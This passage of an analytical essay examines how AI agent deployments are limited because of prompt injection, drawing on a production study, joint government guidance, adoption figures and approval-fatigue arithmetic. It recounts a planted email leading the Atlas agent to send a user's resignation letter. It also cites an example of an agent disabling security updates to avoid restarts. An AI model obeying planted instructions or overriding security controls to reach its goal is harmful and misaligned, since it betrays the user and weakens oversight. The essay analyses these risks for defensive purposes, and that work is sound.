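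Wider access can increase total harm even as each agent gets safer. The safeguards in the 2025 pilot roughly halved the success rate of attacks. If a company halves that rate but gives access to ten times as many users, and each user faces as many attacks as before, about five times as many attacks will succeed.

OpenAI kept the agent in its Atlas browser available after users showed that it was vulnerable to prompt injection. Users published examples within days of the browser's release in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI pointed to its safeguards, such as a mode in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts. In December, it sent users a more resistant model after finding a new type of attack with its own automated attacker. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation letter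 to the chief executive.

OpenAI therefore responded to the flaw with redesign and tolerated the part it couldn't fix. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, said it was reasonable to question whether the trade-off made sense for everyday users. In OpenAI's favour, it had seen little use of prompt injection by real attackers as of November 2025. Florêncio and Herley's economic analysis could explain this, but an agent with access to payments and email gives criminals more reason to attack.

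### How companies limit the agents they use

The best public study of agents at work is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had put agents into production or a pilot. They also surveyed people who build agents and received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about systems in production or a pilot.

The teams gave their agents little autonomy. Of the 60 people who answered the question, 68% said that their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Because the sample is small, the first figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had laid out in advance. For example, one agent that handles insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews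 the medical need and then identifies risks.

The interviewed teams mainly cited difficult tasks, unpredictable planning and slow responses, rather than exploitability, as their reasons for limiting the number of steps agents could take. They said they put quality and correctness ahead of security. In the survey, 38% of respondents ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top development challenge, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

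But limits imposed because agents are unreliable can also protect against attacks. One team's agent diagnoses software failures and writes bug reports but can't change the live system. This prevents damage whether the agent misunderstands the failure or somebody plants instructions in a log file. Teams told Pan and colleagues that such limits provided security implicitly. If agents become reliable enough to work unsupervised, companies may therefore remove the limits and lose this protection without having considered it separately.

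The protection is also incomplete. Of the deployed agents, 69% retrieved confidential data, and an agent that can't change anything might still reveal what it reads. About half served a company's own employees, which reduces contact with strangers, but they may still read emails and documents from outside the company.

Security did restrict some deployments directly. In five of the 20 cases, the agent had to fit into older systems with existing security and compliance requirements, which limited its functions or narrowed its use. Some companies also banned certain third-party libraries for building agents, so their teams wrote their own, which counts as redesign.

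Pan and colleagues studied only agents that had reached users, so their study is good evidence about whether teams restrict agents but poor evidence about whether they cancel them. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and many survey respondents came through the researchers' professional networks, conferences or an online course. The 220 responses that didn't concern deployed systems can't be counted as deterred projects, since those respondents may have been experimenting or still building.

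### What governments advise

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance by six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also say that a person should approve actions that could do serious damage, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

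*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs doing at all before giving it to an agent. The NSA's announcement of the guidance (2026) recommends introducing agents gradually and reassessing them as threats change.

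This official guidance advises restricting deployment, partly because of prompt injection. The agencies also worry about agents that misbehave without an attacker. In one of their examples, an agent whose goal is to keep a computer running might disable security updates to avoid restarts. The guidance would therefore make sense even if nobody could hijack an agent. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice after an incident that it linked to an agent pursuing its goal in an unintended way.

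Many companies would have to cut back to follow the guidance. The agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues were mostly used to increase productivity, and the 69% that retrieved confidential data would probably not meet the guidance's condition that tasks be non-sensitive. The survey predates the guidance, so it can't show that companies ignored it. The agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and support "mission-critical capabilities". Agents were therefore already doing more than low-risk work in some of the areas where the agencies most wanted caution.

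The guidance is advisory and doesn't let the agencies refuse a deployment. It may still influence buyers, because a manager who ignores it and then suffers an attack will have trouble claiming that nobody warned them. Evidence of this would be a contract or security policy that cites the guidance and denies an agent access it would otherwise have had.

### Why low use doesn't prove fear

Reliable public figures on the use of agents are scarce, and many of the available surveys come from companies that sell protection or monitoring. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey published by Cisco, which sells monitoring software, in which 38% of 2,050 IT and engineering staff said their organisation had no clearly defined owner for monitoring AI. This suggests many organisations deployed AI before deciding who should monitor it, but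 the survey doesn't measure how many agents are in use or how many projects stopped. Fogel's remark that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them has a similar weakness, because he works for a security vendor and Poireault reports no figures to support it.

Figures for individual products are more useful. The Information reported, citing a person with knowledge of the product, that about 4 million paying subscribers used ChatGPT Agent each week around its launch in July 2025, and fewer than 1 million did a few months later. OpenAI had hoped that 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users would use it.

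| Measure | Users | Share of 35 million paying users | Share of all 680 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, around launch | 4 million | 11% | 0.6% |
| A few months later | Under 1 million | Under 3% | Under 0.15% |

If the goal referred to everyone who used ChatGPT, the agent never came close to meeting it. If it referred to paying customers, the agent met the goal briefly and then lost at least three-quarters of its users. OpenAI also halved its forecast of revenue from agents in 2025, to $1.4 billion.

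The source attributed the fall in users to people not quite knowing what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. Publicity about prompt injection is another possible explanation, since the fall came in the same months as OpenAI's warnings and the first attacks on Atlas. But many users had tried the agent and not come back, which fits disappointment at least as well as fear. These figures come from one anonymous person and cover one product in 2025, so they are weak evidence about agents in general in 2026.

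Exploitability may still have contributed by making the product less convenient. On sensitive sites, ChatGPT's agent pauses if the user leaves the tab. If a person needs ten minutes to compare bank statements and the agent needs eight, a user who has to watch the whole time saves only two minutes, or nothing if writing the request takes that long. Such a user might give up on the agent without having heard of prompt injection. Neither a survey about fear of hacking nor a count of cancelled products would capture this effect.

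### Approval by people who would rather not be asked

Asking the user is one of the few general answers to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument, because the user may know whether a claimed approval is real. This works only if users read the requests. OpenAI tells users to read them carefully, and compares watching an agent on a banking site to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car.

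Checking an agent's approval requests can take a careful user a lot of time. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests a day, each takes ten seconds to check, and one in 10,000 results from an attack. The user would meet an attack about every 200 days and spend nearly 28 hours on checks in between. If the typical attack would cost $200, someone who values their time at $20 an hour would lose less by approving everything without checking. An agent that asked only about payments and messages to strangers might make five requests a day. If all the attacks were among those five, the user would need less than three hours of checks to catch each one.

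Anthropic's release notes for November 2025 describe an option to approve a plan once and then let Claude carry out the whole task within its limits "without asking for permission until it's done". The same update let users schedule tasks to run automatically. Three months earlier, Anthropic had advised against letting the Chrome agent act without human intervention.

The new option suggests that Anthropic expected customers to want fewer interruptions despite its warnings, but it doesn't show how many customers chose it or whether they understood the risk. Approving a plan also gives more protection than approving nothing, since the agent is supposed to stay within the plan. A randomised experiment could show whether reading about a successful attack makes users less likely to choose fewer approvals.
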